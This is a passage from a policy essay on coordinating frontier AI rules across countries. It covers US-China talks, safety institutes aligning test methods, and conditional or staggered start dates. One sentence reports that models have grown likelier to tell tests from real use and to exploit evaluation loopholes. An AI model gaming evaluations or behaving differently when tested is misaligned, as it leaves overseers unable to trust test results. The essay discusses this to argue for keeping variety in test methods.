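The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, have also held direct talks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) compares their accounts. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China called for AI to remain "always under human control".

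The most specific claim about the talks is the least well documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that narrower promise in its published account of the meeting.

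Neither country has a general AI statute, so their leaders had no such laws to reconcile and could move quickly. An incident channel needs only officials who will answer it. But the same president or a later one can abandon an unwritten promise without repealing anything.

The channel also depends on federal officials learning about incidents. California is allowed to pass developers' reports to the federal government but is not required to, and without those reports federal officials may have nothing to send to Beijing. A federal reporting law would therefore make the channel more useful even if China never adopted a matching law.

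### What safety institutes can align without legislation

Government scientists can make progress toward international agreement while legislators wait. A network of national AI safety institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States. Its most practical task, agreeing on how to test a model, needs no new law.

Two institutes can get very different results from the same model if their methods differ. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will measure a 20% success rate, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will measure about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The institutes also have to agree on which tools the model may use, how to phrase the task and how to score partial success. Once they do, a government can use another's results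 without repeating the test, and laws that later refer to test results will mean much the same thing in each country.

Technical cooperation can also include people whose governments haven't joined the network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) had contributors from Britain's institute, the EU AI Office and Shanghai AI Lab, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their participation doesn't commit any government, but it means officials in rival countries will have colleagues who already share some methods.

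Burnham is relying on this kind of work. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain's institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and offered its expertise to other countries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that people often don't make clear what they mean by "standards". A standard could be a method for measuring hacking ability, a procedure for managing risk, or a limit on how much ability is acceptable. Scientists can largely settle the measurement method, but the limit is a political decision about how much risk the public should bear.

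The institutes also can't give each other legal powers, so the same test result could lead to an investigation in Brussels and have no legal effect in London. Governments can redirect their institutes, too. The American institute replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in its name in 2025, and the network dropped "safety" from its own name later that year.

A shared method can still be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If every institute used the same flawed test, they would all miss the same danger, so some variety in methods is worth keeping.

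### Should frontier rules start together?

The argument for a common start date begins with the premise that models cross borders. A developer can train a model in one country and offer it in many others, and a criminal can use it against a hospital in a country where nobody sells it. People in a country with rules are therefore still exposed to models from countries without them. This premise is sound, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because a regulator can't withdraw a copy that someone has already saved abroad.

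Its next premise, that developers can move, is weaker because moving doesn't free a company from a law based on sales, such as the EU AI Act. But such laws place few limits on a model that a company keeps for its own use. If the main danger is that AI improves itself inside a laboratory, as Burnham fears, the rules that matter are those on training and internal use, and a developer could avoid them by moving the work.

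The last premise is that gaps between start dates encourage a race among developers and among governments. A developer that has to pause for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments may keep their rules light to attract developers. Companies also have a reason to release models before the later law takes effect if it exempts existing products.

The strength of this argument depends on what the rule requires. Incident reports are a small burden for developers and are useful even if only one government collects them, so starting these duties at different times does little harm. A limit on training, or a power to halt a release, could make a developer lose its lead. Few governments will impose such rules on their own companies while rivals remain unrestricted, so it matters a great deal that governments start them at the same time.

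The main objection to simultaneous adoption is that staggered starts let later governments learn from earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. If twenty governments adopted an untested rule on the same day, any mistake in it would affect all of them, and nobody could compare places with and without the rule. The governments would also have to wait for the slowest legislature.

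A government that legislates later can learn about administration from earlier laws, such as which reporting forms produce clear information and how much an audit costs. It will learn much less about whether a rule prevents catastrophes, because they are too rare to provide much evidence. There is therefore a good case for staggering rules on reporting and audits, but a weak one for staggering limits on the most dangerous work, where a year's delay might teach governments very little and the harm could be irreversible.

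### Three ways to join calendars

Governments that can't start together have other ways to bring their timetables closer.

#### Common review dates

Governments can agree to reconsider their laws at the same time while each keeps its own. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries' first targets ended in different years, mostly 2025 or 2030. In 2021 the countries agreed to encourage a common five-year cycle, in which they submit targets for 2035 in 2025 and targets for 2040 in 2030. A common cycle makes the targets easier to compare and lets each government respond to what others offer.

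AI laws already have reviews that governments could align, such as California's annual review of its definitions and the European Commission's 2029 report on the AI Act. If the two coincided, officials could at least consider changing their compute thresholds together. Aligning reviews fits the G20's September wording because it leaves every decision to national governments. That also makes it a weak measure, because governments could miss the agreed dates without consequence, as most countries did with the February 2025 deadline for new climate targets.

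#### Expiry clauses

Governments have to revisit an agreement or law that ends on a fixed date. The science and technology agreement between the United States and China, first signed in 1979, was normally renewed every five years. American officials had grown worried about security, and the agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. That December the two governments signed a narrower version limited to basic research. Without the expiry date, the old terms could have continued by default.

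Expiry dates are useful for technical rules that may become outdated, such as a compute threshold. They are riskier for safeguards, because a government can end a safeguard by doing nothing. The science agreement lapsed for over three months before its replacement, and the audit duty in the June 2026 federal draft could lapse in the same way.

#### Duties that start when others adopt them

A government that fears acting alone can also pass a law whose duties begin only when certain others have acted. In the earlier lone-mover example, suppose government A passes a law that takes effect only when B passes one. B can no longer get 5 by waiting while A acts. It now gets 4 if both act and 1 if neither does, so it should act.

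The Council of Europe convention sets a mild condition by requiring five ratifications before it takes effect. Connecticut set a stronger one in its 2013 law on labelling genetically engineered food. The law would take effect only after four other states, including a neighbour, had passed similar laws, and the northeastern states among them had to have more than 20 million people in total. Too few states followed, and in 2016 Congress pre-empted state labelling laws before Connecticut's took effect.

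A treaty can be written to take effect only once enough countries have ratified it, but whether this works depends largely on which ratifications it requires. Most governments can still wait while a few act if the requirement is too easy to meet, but if it names every important country, any one of them can block the rest. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

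Britain could use a condition of this kind for compulsory testing before release, the duty it has most reason to fear imposing alone. Parliament could pass the duty now and have it start once the EU and the United States required similar tests. Ministers could then use the law in G20 negotiations, and developers would have no reason to withhold models from Britain in the meantime. But if the United States never required such tests, the British duty would never take effect.
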